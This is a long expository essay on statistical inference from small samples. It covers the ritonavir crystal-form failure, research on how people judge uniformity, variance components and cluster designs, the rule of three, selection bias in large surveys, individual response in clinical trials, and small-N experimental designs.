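Norton is right that the prior and the description have to come from knowledge of the subject. But even rough probabilities can show, as the word "generally" cannot, which doubt matters more and which observation would help. If a chemist thinks there is a 5% chance that a compound has a second crystal form and, independently, a 2% chance that someone mislabelled the tube, then the conclusion about all samples of the compound is about 93% probable. Another crystal from the same tube would not reduce the doubt about the label, but a sample from another supplier could.

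### A drug that changed its crystals

The HIV drug ritonavir shows how a well-supported belief in uniformity can fail. Abbott Laboratories began commercial production in January 1996 and sold the drug as Norvir. According to the company's own account, *Norvir Advisory*, it made about 240 batches, and none failed the test of how well the drug dissolves. Then, in late May and early June 1998, ten batches in a row failed. Abbott's investigators discovered a previously unknown crystal form, which they called Form II. It has the same molecules in a different arrangement, dissolves more slowly and is less soluble.

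Abbott stopped making the original capsules. The drug-industry newsletter Pink Sheet covered the shortage in *Abbott Norvir Capsule Production Problem Leaves Liquid As Only Formulation* and later reported that Abbott had reformulated the capsules to suit the new crystals. Researchers have since made a third crystal form.

An observer who began with even odds that all batches would pass, and otherwise treated every pass rate as equally probable, would have been 99.6% sure of it after 240 successes. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that the next ten batches would all fail was about four in a billion billion. When something so improbable happens, the model is almost certainly wrong. The mistake here was to treat the batches as independent. Form II is more stable, but a new crystal form needs a first crystal to grow from. Once some exists, tiny traces can seed more, so one batch can affect the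 next. The 240 successes came from a factory without Form II, so they were little evidence of what would happen once it appeared.

Chemists acknowledged the risk of polymorphism when they added "generally" to Haüy's principle. Crystallising ritonavir at many temperatures and from many solvents would have tested for polymorphism more directly than making another hundred batches in the usual way. Even such a search cannot prove that no other form exists.

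### How people judge uniformity

Most people who generalise from a few cases have no theory of why the cases should be alike. The island experiment by Nisbett and colleagues shows what they rely on instead. Given one, three or twenty cases, students estimated how common each of six properties was and explained each estimate. About 85% of them had never taken a college statistics course. For both the conductivity and the green flame of the invented element floridium, the most common estimate was 100%, even from a single sample.

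| Property | Students citing uniformity | Their average estimate | Students citing variety | Their average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridium conducts electricity | 31 | 98% | 8 | 82% |
| Floridium burns green | 31 | 97% | 6 | 82% |
| Tribesmen are brown | 31 | 98% | 8 | 80% |
| Birds nest in eucalyptus trees | 8 | 96% | 19 | 78% |
| Birds are blue | 6 | 95% | 22 | 75% |
| Tribesmen are obese | 5 | 79% | 31 | 53% |

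The other students mostly restated the evidence or said that the rest would resemble the sample. For every property, students who cited uniformity gave higher estimates than those who cited variety. The students wrote their reasons after their estimates, so some may have been justifying a number they had already chosen.

Larger samples clearly raised the estimates for obesity. They may also have raised them for the birds' colour, but an effect of that size would arise by chance about 11% of the time. Sample size made no clear difference for floridium, though estimates that started near 100% had little room to rise. Ten students complained that a sample was too small, nine of them about the birds or obesity, where most students expected variety.

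Without formal training, then, the students adjusted their conclusions to how much variety they expected. But those expectations could be wrong, and two further lines of research show how easily other influences can shift expectations like these.

### Groups that seem more alike from a distance

In 1980 the psychologists George Quattrone and Edward Jones showed students at Princeton and Rutgers videotapes of a young man making a choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music. The viewers then estimated how many of 100 participants in the same experiment had chosen each option. Nisbett and colleagues report that viewers generalised more from one man's choice when they believed that he and the other participants attended the rival university. Quattrone and Jones proposed that people know many members of their own group and so notice how much those members differ.

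Nisbett and colleagues repeated the experiment in their Study 2, with 115 students at the University of Michigan. The tapes supposedly showed students at either Michigan or Ohio State. Among viewers who received no other instructions, the difference was about as large as in the original, but the evidence for it was weak. If the label on the tape had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The paper reports a figure between 5% and 10%, which is correct only if we ignore differences in the opposite direction.

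The other viewers first listed the university's ten most common majors, five most common ethnic backgrounds and five most common religious backgrounds. They then generalised more from a single student's choice, and chance alone would produce an effect of this size about 4% of the time. Most of the increase came from students judging their own university, but there were too few data to establish that making the list affected these students more than those judging Ohio State.

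Making the list directed the students' attention to what their fellow students had in common, but gave them no new information about anyone's taste in music. In a 1981 experiment by the psychologist Linda Silka, people tried to remember either the average or the range of a set of scores. A week later, those who had tried to remember the average were more likely to see a new score as a real change. In both experiments, what people had been thinking about affected how much variation they allowed for.

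Outsiders may sometimes judge the variety within a group more accurately than its members do. Nisbett and colleagues suspected that students overestimate the variety at their own universities, where most people are of similar age and background. The original experiment shows that people judge the two groups differently, but finding out which judgement is more accurate would require measuring how much the students' choices vary.

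### Expecting small samples to mirror populations

Professional researchers make a related mistake. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, first published in 1971, Tversky and Kahneman (1982) describe asking two small groups at meetings of psychologists about an experiment on 20 people that had given a statistically significant result, 2.23 standard errors from zero. They asked how likely 10 more people were to give a significant result by themselves, on a test only for an effect in the same direction. The median answer was 85%. Husereau, Cousineau and colleagues (2024), in *A Compendium of Common Heuristics, Misconceptions, and Biased Reasoning*, give the correct answer as about 48%.

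The lower figure follows because standard errors vary inversely with the square root of the sample size. With half as many people, an effect of the same size would be 2.23/√2, or 1.58, standard errors from zero. The test requires 1.645, so even if the first experiment measured the effect exactly, the second would fall short slightly more than half the time. Allowing for error in the first experiment, with a flat prior for the size of the effect, gives the second a 48% chance of reaching significance. The psychologists answered as though both the first 20 people and the next 10 would represent the population almost perfectly.

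In another of Tversky and Kahneman's questions, the average IQ in a city is 100 and the first of 50 randomly chosen children scores 150. The expected average for all 50 is 101, because the other 49 should still average 100. Many people answered 100, as if the later scores would be low enough to offset the first. Husereau and colleagues describe this as a belief that random samples correct themselves.

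The 1971 paper offers less evidence than its influence suggests. In *Should we believe in the “belief in the law of small numbers”?*, Syed (2023) called the paper "shockingly sparse" on its method, sample and findings, and knew of no replication. Syed was recommending Hong and Feldman's plan to put reworded versions of the questions to the general public. One reviewer of the plan noted that answering 100 when the correct answer is 101 is a very small error.

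Better-documented experiments support part of the claim. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) paid people according to their answers about coin flips. Participants overestimated how often short sequences would be balanced between heads and tails, and underestimated how often large samples would be close to balanced. They therefore put too much trust in small samples and too little in large ones.

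Training may help. Bishop, Thompson and Parker (2022), in *Can we shift belief in the ‘Law of Small Numbers’?*, gave 100 people with backgrounds in science or social science a task with samples of different sizes. With practice, they became better at judging whether two samples came from the same population, and 38% said they had learned to wait for larger samples. Waiting is a good habit when cases vary, but it is unnecessary when they don't, as with samples of bismuth.

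The mistake can also make real variation seem puzzling. According to *"Belief in the law of small numbers" as a way to understand the continuing appeal of junk science* (2025), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, even scientists in fields with high variation expect all the evidence to point the same way. If half of all studies of a real effect would miss significance, researchers should expect a mixture of positive and negative results.

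### Before trusting a sense that cases are alike

Suppose a candle maker melts one block of beeswax from a new supplier, finds that it melts at 63°C, and wants to know whether to rely on this figure for the next twenty blocks. It helps to ask first how alike the blocks need to be. If any melting point between 60 and 66°C is good enough for making candles, the candle maker needs to assume much less about the blocks than if they must all melt within half a degree of 63.

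The candle maker needs a reason to think the blocks are alike. Bees of one species produce wax of fairly similar composition, but a supplier may blend it with cheaper paraffin. If so, how alike the blocks are depends on the supplier's recipe and how closely the factory follows it. The candle maker might learn more about this from a phone call or a chemical test than from melting five more blocks. The candle maker can also check how closely blocks from earlier suppliers matched.

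One question is whether an exception could have turned up yet. If all the blocks so far came in one delivery, they may have come from the same vat, and a change of recipe would affect only later deliveries. Melting one block from each of three deliveries would be a better test than melting three from the same box.

The candle maker should also decide in advance what would count as an exception. Suppose a later block melts at 55°C and the candle maker says it can't be real beeswax. That may be true, but the candle maker needs to check it with a test other than the melting point. Otherwise no result could count against "all real beeswax melts at about 63°C", and the claim wouldn't help predict the melting point of the next block in the box.

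Finally, someone who knew the blocks better might find them less alike. A beekeeper, for example, might know of differences that the candle maker has never noticed. Without a beekeeper to ask, the candle maker can list ways the blocks might differ and estimate how many of the next twenty will melt near 63°C, then list what the blocks have in common and estimate again. If the two estimates are far apart, the sense that the blocks are alike probably depends more on what the candle maker was just thinking about than on knowledge of wax.

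## When the cases differ from one another

If a supplier's blocks vary, melting one still gives the candle maker some information about the others. How much depends on τ, the standard deviation of the real differences between units. McElreath's students tossed a single globe with a fixed share of water, so τ did not enter their calculation. Suppose instead that an astronomer wants to know the average share of water on a large class of planets. Each planet has an accurate globe, and the astronomer picks globes at random and tosses them. The planets' shares have an average of 0.7, which the astronomer doesn't know, and a τ of 0.2.

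### Many planets instead of one

The proportion of water in n tosses of one planet can miss the class average for two reasons. The planet's own share p differs from the average, with a variance of τ², or 0.04. The tosses also miss the planet's own share, with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The value of p(1 − p) differs from planet to planet, and its average over the class is

0.7 × 0.3 − 0.2² = 0.17

A globe with exactly 70% water would give 0.21. The average is lower because very wet and very dry planets give more predictable tosses. Since the two errors are uncorrelated, their variances add, and averaging over k randomly chosen planets divides the sum by k:

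variance of the estimate = τ²/k + 0.17/(kn)

Statisticians call the two terms *variance components*. Tossing the same planets more often reduces only the second term, while adding planets reduces both.

| Planets (k) | Tosses of each (n) | Total tosses | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 0.24 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 0.20 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.18 | 6.5 |
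| 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.15 | 9 |
| 9 | 100 | 900 | 0.07 | 45 |

Tossing nine planets once each gives a better estimate than tossing one planet 900 times. Even six planets tossed once each give a better estimate than any number of tosses of a single planet, because 0.21/6 = 0.035, which is less than 0.04.

An astronomer who forgot that all 900 tosses came from one planet would calculate a standard error of about 0.015 instead of 0.20. The resulting 95% interval would still be a good one for that planet, but it would contain the class average only about one time in ten.

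### Observations that come in clusters

The last column of the table gives the number of single tosses, each of a different random planet, that would be equally accurate. The same calculation works for any observations that come in groups, or *clusters*, such as pupils in schools or patients of one doctor. Let σ² be the average variance within a cluster. The *intracluster correlation* is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters:

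ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

With n observations from each of k clusters, the effective sample size is

kn/(1 + ρ(n − 1))

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* calls the denominator the *design effect* and says that most intracluster correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, although the range is very wide. For the planets, ρ is 0.04/0.21, or 0.19. The effective sample size can't exceed k/ρ, which is 5.25 for one planet, however many tosses the astronomer makes.

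If ρ is zero, every observation counts in full. If ρ is 1, the members of a cluster are identical and the effective sample size is k. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that there is then no advantage in measuring more than one member of each cluster. The schoolchildren's peak-flow readings were close to this extreme. Each child is a cluster of readings, and ρ is 0.90, so four readings of one child give only as much information as 1.08 readings of different children for estimating the average for all children.

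Even a small ρ matters when clusters are large. *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)* reports that the planners of this national survey expected intracluster correlations between 0.005 and 0.036 and could examine 40 to 50 people in each sampling area. At those correlations, 50 people from one area provide as much information as 18 to 40 people drawn at random from the whole country. The planners concluded that adding areas was more efficient than examining more people in each.

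Observations made on the same occasion can also form a cluster. Suppose one planet's seas freeze and thaw, so that its share of water varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.2 around a long-run average of 0.7. Nine tosses in a single year estimate the long-run average with a standard error of 0.24, and one toss in each of nine independent years with a standard error of 0.15. But neighbouring years usually resemble each other. If the correlation between one year and the next is 0.5, and it halves with each further year, a long run of years estimates the average about as precisely as a third as many independent years would.

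The astronomer can choose planets at random from the whole class, but a sample of tosses can't include any from next year. If something new happens, as when a second crystal form appeared in the ritonavir factory, earlier observations may give no hint of it, even if they were well spread over time.

### Groups that the sample misses

A standard deviation of 0.2 could describe planets spread smoothly around the average, or a majority of similar planets and a small group of very different ones. A small sample can easily include none of that group. If the group makes up a share g of the population, the probability that a random sample of n planets includes none of it is (1 − g)ⁿ.

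| Share of the population | Chance that 5 random cases miss the group | Cases needed for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

Missing a group matters more when that group is very different from the rest. Suppose one insurance customer in a hundred claims $10,000 a year and the rest claim nothing, so the average claim is $100. A random sample of twenty customers will include no claimant 82% of the time. The sample's average, standard deviation and standard error will then all be zero, so the standard error won't reveal that the estimate is too low.

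Turning the calculation round gives a limit on how common exceptions could be when none has appeared. An exception rate g is hard to reconcile with n clean cases if it would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest rate that passes this test is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 cases without an exception, the limit is 3%. After five cases the exact limit is 45%, but 3/n gives 60%, so the approximation is too inaccurate for the smallest samples. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends it for more than 30 cases.

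Eypasch and colleagues wanted surgeons to remember this "rule of three", which the Canadian statistician J. A. Hanley had explained in a 1983 paper. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations to remove an appendix or gall bladder. None of the series reported an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the results were still compatible with a rate as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

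The limit doesn't take into account what anyone knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses one of Hanley's examples, a new dye for X-ray imaging. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one has reacted. The rule of three puts the limit at 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's risk. Winkler and colleagues suppose that a doctor expected the new dye to be about as risky as the old one and was 95% sure its risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, that doctor can be 95% sure the risk is below 0.11%.

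Using a prior meant to express ignorance does not avoid the problem. After ten cases with no exception, the flat prior gives a 95% limit of 24%, but other supposedly neutral priors, which put more weight near 0 and 1, can give limits arbitrarily close to zero. Jaynes's prior for complete ignorance is the extreme case of these.

Choosing the highest plausible rate to be cautious can also backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a trial of a screening test that had given about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. If the test never gave false alarms, she would certainly have had it. Winkler and colleagues combined the record with expert opinion to get an expected false-alarm rate of 1 in 14,000, which makes her chance of having the disorder about 5%. The cautious rate of 3 in 13,000 more than halves that apparent chance,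 to about 2%.

In all these formulas, n is the number of independently chosen units. Five hundred observations of five people are as likely to miss a group as one observation of each person.

### Who gets into the sample

The calculations so far assume that every unit had the same chance of being chosen. If the astronomer could toss only the globes of planets near a particular star, and those planets were unusually dry, tossing more of them would not correct the estimate, just as repeated readings do not correct for a scale with a badly set zero.

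An identity published by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng shows what determines the size of this error. According to Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the difference between a sample's average and the population's is always

error = r × √((1 − f)/f) × τ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and r is the correlation, across the whole population, between a unit's value and whether it is in the sample. Meng writes the last term as σ, but he assumes that the recorded values are correct, so it measures real differences between units. The identity is algebraic, so it holds exactly for any sample, however it was obtained.

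In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, half are vaccinated. A survey gets answers from 30 of the vaccinated adults and 20 of the others, so 60% of respondents are vaccinated and the error is 10 percentage points. In the identity, f is 0.5, so the middle term is 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 because half the population is vaccinated, and r is 0.2. The product is 0.1, which matches the survey's error.

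If τ is zero, the error is zero however the sample is chosen, and Meng remarks that a sample of one is then enough. A chemist who wants the melting point of bismuth can therefore use whichever piece is nearest. Polling whoever is nearest can give the wrong result, because voters differ and the ones nearby may differ from the rest.

Random selection keeps r very small, even though the voters still differ from one another as much as before. In a population of N, r is typically about 1/√(N − 1), or about 0.00007 for the 231 million people eligible to vote in the United States in 2016. Meng compares random selection to stirring soup before tasting it, though a spoonful is more like a large random sample than like a single voter.

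When people decide for themselves whether to answer, r can be much larger and still look negligible. If r is 0.05 and half the population has answered, the effective sample size is at most 400. Meng used a large survey from around the 2016 election to estimate an r of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's supporters, who were slightly less likely than others to report their preference. At that value, answers from 2.3 million people would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

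Researchers cannot calculate r from the sample alone, because everyone in it answered. They have to compare its result with the true value from another source. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) used the official count of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
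|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4 points |

The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is at most 0.5, so an error of 17 points is typical of a random sample of eight or nine people. Bradley and colleagues calculate an effective sample size below ten for the Facebook survey in April as well. The survey's stated margins of error, based on a quarter of a million answers, were too narrow to see on their chart. The smallest survey's 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of its 11 waves.

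Education is part of the explanation. Adults with no more than a high-school education make up 39% of the population but only 21% of the Facebook sample, even after weighting, and they were less likely than graduates to be vaccinated. Education can't be the whole explanation, because the Census survey corrected for education and race and was still far off. Axios–Ipsos recruited people by post and gave internet access to those who lacked it.

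The official count may also have been off. If it was wrong by 5%, the Facebook survey's error could have been from 14 to 20 points, which would not change the ranking much. Small surveys are not necessarily accurate either. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the official figure. A survey of a thousand volunteers is no more accurate than a survey of a million, but a small budget can pay for recruiting a thousand people carefully.

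A trial can select occasions as well as people. Senn (2018), in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, imagines a patient who enters a trial because her blood pressure is above 130/90, takes a drug and then measures 120/80. The drug may have worked, or her usual pressure may be about 125/85 and the trial may have admitted her on a day when it was high and measured her again on a day when it was low.

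### Telling real differences from noise

If selection and sample design both depend on whether units differ, an observer needs some way to find out. The variation in the results is not enough to tell. When the astronomer tosses each of nine planets once, the results have the same probabilities as nine tosses of a single globe with 70% water. Either could produce six waters and three lands, and no analysis of that record could show whether the planets differ.

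Many medical trials have the same structure. Senn (2004), in *Individual response to treatment*, imagines 1,000 men with erectile dysfunction who each try a new treatment once. It works for 700 of them. This result fits equally well with a treatment that always works for 70% of patients and one that works for every patient 70% of the time. People tend to conclude the first, and may start looking for the gene that distinguishes those patients.

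The difficulty remains when the outcome is measured on a scale. Senn gives the example of a trial comparing two asthma drugs, in which doctors count a patient as a responder if the patient breathes out at least 200 millilitres more in one second on one drug than on the other. Suppose the true advantage is 250 millilitres for every patient, and each patient's readings vary between occasions with a standard deviation of 100. The difference between two readings, one on each drug, then has a standard deviation of √2 × 100, or 141, so it will fall below 200 in 36% of patients. The trial would label these patients non-responders, although every patient benefits equally.

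Repeating the comparison in the same patients can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose 24 of 32 patients respond the first time and 24 respond the second.

| Result of the two comparisons | If response is a fixed trait | If response varies by occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Responds both times | 24 | 18 |
| Responds only the first time | 0 | 6 |
| Responds only the second time | 0 | 6 |
| Responds neither time | 8 | 2 |

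Real data can fall anywhere between these columns. In a trial described in Senn's 2018 article, 71 patients each took a lower and a higher dose of the same drug. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither and 14 to the higher dose only. The remaining eight responded only to the lower dose, which makes little sense if response is a fixed trait, since a patient helped by a low dose should normally benefit from a high one. Senn explains that response varied from one occasion to the next.

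The same mistake can occur with groups of patients. In a trial of the heart drug propranolol at 31 centres, 7.2% of patients on the drug died, compared with 9.8% on placebo, but at 10 of the centres more patients died on the drug than on placebo. One analysis concluded that the drug might harm certain kinds of patient. Senn and the statistician Frank Harrell reanalysed the trial and found no more variation between centres than chance would produce. Each centre had so few deaths that we would expect about 10 such reversals even if the drug worked equally well everywhere.

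Trials that give each patient both treatments more than once are uncommon. *Response heterogeneity* explains that they are often too long, too expensive or unethical, and that they assume the effects of one treatment wear off before the next begins, which may not be true of psychological therapy. The comparison also can't be repeated if the patient is cured or dies.

Ordinary trials do provide weaker evidence about whether patients respond differently. If a treatment adds the same amount to everyone's outcome, it leaves the spread of outcomes unchanged. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* points out that a wider spread in the treated group than in the placebo group can therefore indicate different responses. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* reviewed published trials and found that in most of them the spread hardly changed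 or fell. This is some evidence against large differences in response, but not proof, because a treatment that helps the sickest patients most can also leave the spread unchanged or reduce it.

When repeated observations of several units are available, estimating τ is straightforward. The averages of n readings would differ between units even if the units were identical, with a variance of σ²/n, so we subtract that part:

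τ² ≈ (variance of the units' averages) − σ²/n

Noise accounts for only about 3% of the variance of the children's peak-flow averages, so the children really do differ.

The planets are harder because each toss is noisy. If all planets had 70% water, two tosses of the same planet would agree 58% of the time. With a τ of 0.2, they would agree 66% of the time. Favouring the correct hypothesis by 20 to 1 on average would take about 170 planets, tossed twice each. Tossing five planets a hundred times each would almost always show that they differ, because the noise in each planet's average would be only 0.04.

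Even these five planets would leave τ very uncertain. If the units' values follow a bell curve and noise is negligible, the intervals for σ from a few readings also apply to τ from a few units. With three units, for example, the 95% interval for τ runs from about half to over six times the standard deviation of their values.

Two accurately measured units can show that a kind is not uniform, as when one planet is 20% water and another is 90%. Two similar units show much less, because two planets drawn from this varied class will have water shares within 5 percentage points of each other about one time in seven. With noisier data, the formula for τ² can give a negative number, which software often reports as zero. This would happen roughly a quarter of the time for three of these planets tossed nine times each. A reader who sees "no detectable variation between units" should therefore check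 how many units there were. Experimenters who work with two or three animals need another source for their estimate of τ.

### What a few random draws still show

Some conclusions from small samples do not require the units to be alike, or even an estimate of τ. Half of any population lies below its median and half above it, so the chance that five randomly chosen units all lie above the median is (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. The chance that they all lie below it is the same. The median therefore lies between the smallest and the largest of the five with probability 30/32, or 93.75%, whatever the size of the population and however varied it is. Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything* calls this the *rule of five*.

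| Random units | Chance that their range contains the median |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 93.75% |
| 8 | 99.2% |

Suppose that five random planets, carefully measured, have water shares of 41%, 58%, 72%, 80% and 93%. The astronomer can report a range of 41% to 93% for the median planet. That is wide, but assuming a bell curve would hardly help. If the population really does follow one, the range of five values is on average only about 8% wider than the interval that Student's method gives at the same confidence level.

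The rule applies to the median and can fail badly for the average. Five random insurance customers will usually all have claims of zero, which is also the median claim, but the average claim is above zero, so an insurer that based its premiums on the sample would soon go bankrupt. The range also does not show where most of the units lie. An astronomer who already knew something about the planets, or who found five suspiciously similar values, could reasonably give a probability other than 93.75% that the range of that particular sample contains the median.

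Even one random draw can help show which of two types is more common in a population. If the more common type has a share m, the draw has probability m of being that type. Under a flat prior, m ranges evenly from 50% to 100% and averages 75%, so the draw has a 75% chance of being the more common type. Hubbard calls this the *single sample majority rule*. The same calculation gave a 25% chance of a mostly dry globe after one toss had landed on water.

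Hubbard and Samuelson (2014), in *Explaining ‘How to Measure Anything’*, complain that managers dismiss small samples as statistically insignificant without working out how much uncertainty the samples remove. One observation can raise the chance of picking the majority type from 50% to 75%, which is a real gain for someone who must choose now. But the 75% depends on a flat prior, which treats lopsided populations as just as probable as evenly divided ones. If a manager already knows that one type's share is equally likely to be anywhere between 45% and 55%, a single draw shows the majority type only 52.5% of the time. If there is a 90% chance that the population is all one type, and a flat prior covers the rest, the figure is 97.5%.

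## Designing a study with a few well-measured subjects

A researcher planning an experiment can often choose between measuring many people briefly and measuring a few people thoroughly. Some of psychology's most durable results came from measuring a single person. Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how quickly people forget by testing his own memory in a vast number of trials, and Gustav Fechner studied the relation between a stimulus and the sensation it produces largely by experimenting on himself. A 1954 survey of the *Journal of Experimental Psychology* found no large-sample studies in the 1916 issues, but by 1951 more than half of the journal's studies used large samples.

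In 2018 the psychologists Philip Smith and Daniel Little defended an older approach, the *small-N design*, against colleagues who wanted to address psychology's failed replications with larger samples. N is the number of participants, and in a small-N design a few people each complete hundreds or thousands of trials. The experimenter tries to reduce variation before collecting the data. Participants practise until their performance is stable, and the experimenter adjusts the task to each of them, for example by showing each person images at a fixed multiple of the faintest contrast that person can detect. The experimenter then fits a quantitative model to each person's results separately, so each additional person serves as a replication of the whole experiment.

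Vision scientists often publish results from two or three observers, some of them members of the laboratory, and Smith and Little see no sign of a replication crisis in that field. They admit that Fechner and Ebbinghaus are favourable examples, since nobody remembers the single-person studies that led nowhere. Vision science is also a favourable example, because its measurements are precise and its observers tend to agree closely. Its success therefore does not show that three people would be enough to study a trait such as shyness.

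Analysing people one at a time also avoids mistakes that averages can cause. Suppose ten people each grasp a rule suddenly, the first on trial 1, the second on trial 2 and so on. The group's average score rises by ten percentage points per trial, although nobody learned gradually.

### A simulated experiment on four people

Smith and Little compared the two kinds of analysis by simulating a standard experiment on response times. Two changes to a task slow people down, one by 150 milliseconds and the other by 200. If the changes affect separate, successive mental steps, making both changes should slow people by 350 milliseconds. Any extra delay, called an *interaction*, is evidence against that model. In the simulated population, some people had an extra delay of about 50 milliseconds and the others had almost none. Each person completed 400 trials in each of the four conditions, and the noise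 in a single response was 100 milliseconds.

The average for one condition therefore has a standard error of 100/√400, or 5 milliseconds. The extra delay combines four such averages, so its standard error is 10 milliseconds. A delay of 50 milliseconds is five standard errors from zero, and the tests on individuals detected it more than 90% of the time.

The group analysis tested whether the average delay across the four people differed from zero. It almost always detected the delay when all four people had it, but only about 30% of the time when three did, and rarely when two did. For example, delays of 50, 50, 50 and 0 have an average of 37.5 and a standard deviation of 25, so the average is 37.5/12.5, or 3.0, standard errors from zero. With four people, Student's t-test requires 3.18 for significance. The group test matched the individual tests only in much larger groups, and even then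 it did not show that some people had the delay and others did not.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the group test, which estimates the average for a whole population, because four people from a mixed population leave that average very uncertain. The individual tests establish what is true of those four. Smith and Little also chose a population with two sharply different types, though they point out that a researcher might not notice such a division in the raw response times.

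Real participants can differ in this way. In the 1970s, there were several theories of how people decide whether they have detected a faint signal, and some predicted that people would report signals as often as signals occurred. A 1980 study analysed twelve people individually. They differed in whether, or in which direction, they departed from the true frequency, and none of the theories fitted everyone. Research on the question paused, then resumed with better models.

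### Which population?

Smith and Little argue that researchers who run large studies often don't define the population they are studying. A psychologist who tests 200 students may report a standard error for the average person, but the students are not a random sample of people in general. They say that in most of the findings that failed to replicate, nobody had specified the population precisely, because it was never important to the theory. The standard error then describes how much the average would vary between random samples from a population that nobody has identified.

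This is a sound criticism of many large studies, but it applies equally to a study of three members of a laboratory. In both cases the researcher needs a separate reason to think that other people resemble those tested. The larger study is also more likely to include exceptions. If one student in ten responds differently, a sample of three will include none of them 73% of the time, while a sample of 200 will almost certainly include some. But the researcher needs enough trials from each student to recognise them.

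### More trials or more people

The variance of an average over k people with n trials each is τ²/k + σ²/(kn), where τ² is the variance between people and σ² is the variance between trials within a person. If recruiting costs nothing, spreading a fixed number of trials over more people can only help. More trials per person are useful when the researcher wants to know about those particular people, or when each new person is expensive to recruit and people differ little.

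Suppose a laboratory has 60 hours to measure how much a distraction slows people down. Each person needs an hour of practice, after which the laboratory can take 400 measurements an hour, with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds. It could test four people for 15 hours each and get 5,600 measurements per person, or test forty people for an hour and a half each and get 200 measurements per person.

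| What the laboratory wants to know | Standard error with 4 people | Standard error with 40 people |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own delay | 2.7 ms | 14.1 ms |
| The population's average delay, if τ is 2 ms | 1.7 ms | 2.3 ms |
| The population's average delay, if τ is 50 ms | 25.0 ms | 8.2 ms |

Four people are the better choice for the first two purposes and forty for the third. The most efficient number of trials per person for estimating the average is

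n = (σ/τ) × √h

where h is the cost of adding a person, expressed in trials. Here an hour of practice costs 400 trials. If τ is 2 milliseconds, the laboratory should test ten people 2,000 times each. If τ is 50, it should test fifty people 80 times each. It therefore needs an estimate of τ before it can choose, and a very small pilot study is not enough.

*Power contours* (2019) helps researchers plan such studies by plotting *power*, the chance of detecting a real effect, for every combination of trials and participants, using data from eight kinds of experiment. *Memorization Modulates the Lifespan of Event Files* used this method to plan an experiment on memory and response times. In pilot data, the noise was 161 milliseconds and the differences between people were 133. Averaging four trials reduces the noise to 80, well below the differences between people, so the researchers recruited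 210 people and gave each only four trials per condition.

Biologists who measure gene activity in single cells face the same choice. *Simulating paired and longitudinal single-cell RNA sequencing data with rescueSim* simulated a study of five subjects, each sampled twice, which had a power of 44%. Doubling the number of subjects raised the power to 76%, compared with 66% for collecting more cells per sample and 54% for adding sampling times. Adding subjects helped most when subjects varied a lot.

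The materials in an experiment are units too. Someone who responds to the same ten pictures a thousand times provides accurate information about those pictures, but other pictures might have different effects. *Age-Related Differences in Naming Latency Variability* found that the people in its experiment varied more than the items they named, so adding people increased power more than adding items.

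Sometimes the researcher wants to know what share of people show an effect. *Bayesian inference of population prevalence* (Ince, Paton and colleagues, 2021) estimates this share from the number of participants whose own results are statistically significant. In one simulation, the effect was positive in some people and negative in others, and averaged zero across the population. With 500 trials each, 32 of 50 simulated participants had significant results, when chance alone would produce two or three. A test of the average correctly found no average effect, while the new method estimated that 62% of the population would show a detectable effect, with an interval from 47% to 76%.

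Ince and colleagues overstate how little evidence this approach needs. They compare a significant average from 50 people, which would occur by chance 0.8% of the time, with significant results in two people out of five, which they say would occur by chance 0.12% of the time. But 0.12% is the probability of three or more significant results. Two or more would occur by chance 2.3% of the time, so two people out of five are weaker evidence than the average of the 50, and three are stronger. Even three significant results refute only the hypothesis that nobody has the effect.

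### Two monkeys or three

The same choice is hardest in research on monkeys, where using each additional animal raises ethical concerns. Neuroscientists usually record from two monkeys. *Multiattribute Decision-making in Macaques Relies on Direct Attribute Comparisons* explains that two is the smallest number that can demonstrate reproducibility. Its statistical tests use trials or sessions as the observations, and it repeats each analysis in the second animal.

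Fries and Maris (2021), in *What to do if N is two?*, quote a saying in the field: "One monkey is an anecdote, two monkeys are perpetual truth." They think the second monkey adds too little to justify the custom of using two. If a researcher records 60 neurons from one animal and 40 from another, a test on all 100 supports a conclusion about the neurons of those two animals. A conclusion about monkeys in general requires a test that treats each animal as one observation, and with two animals such a test almost never finds a significant effect. If neurons in one monkey double their firing rate, those in the other must increase theirs by about 85% to 115% for the average increase to be significant.

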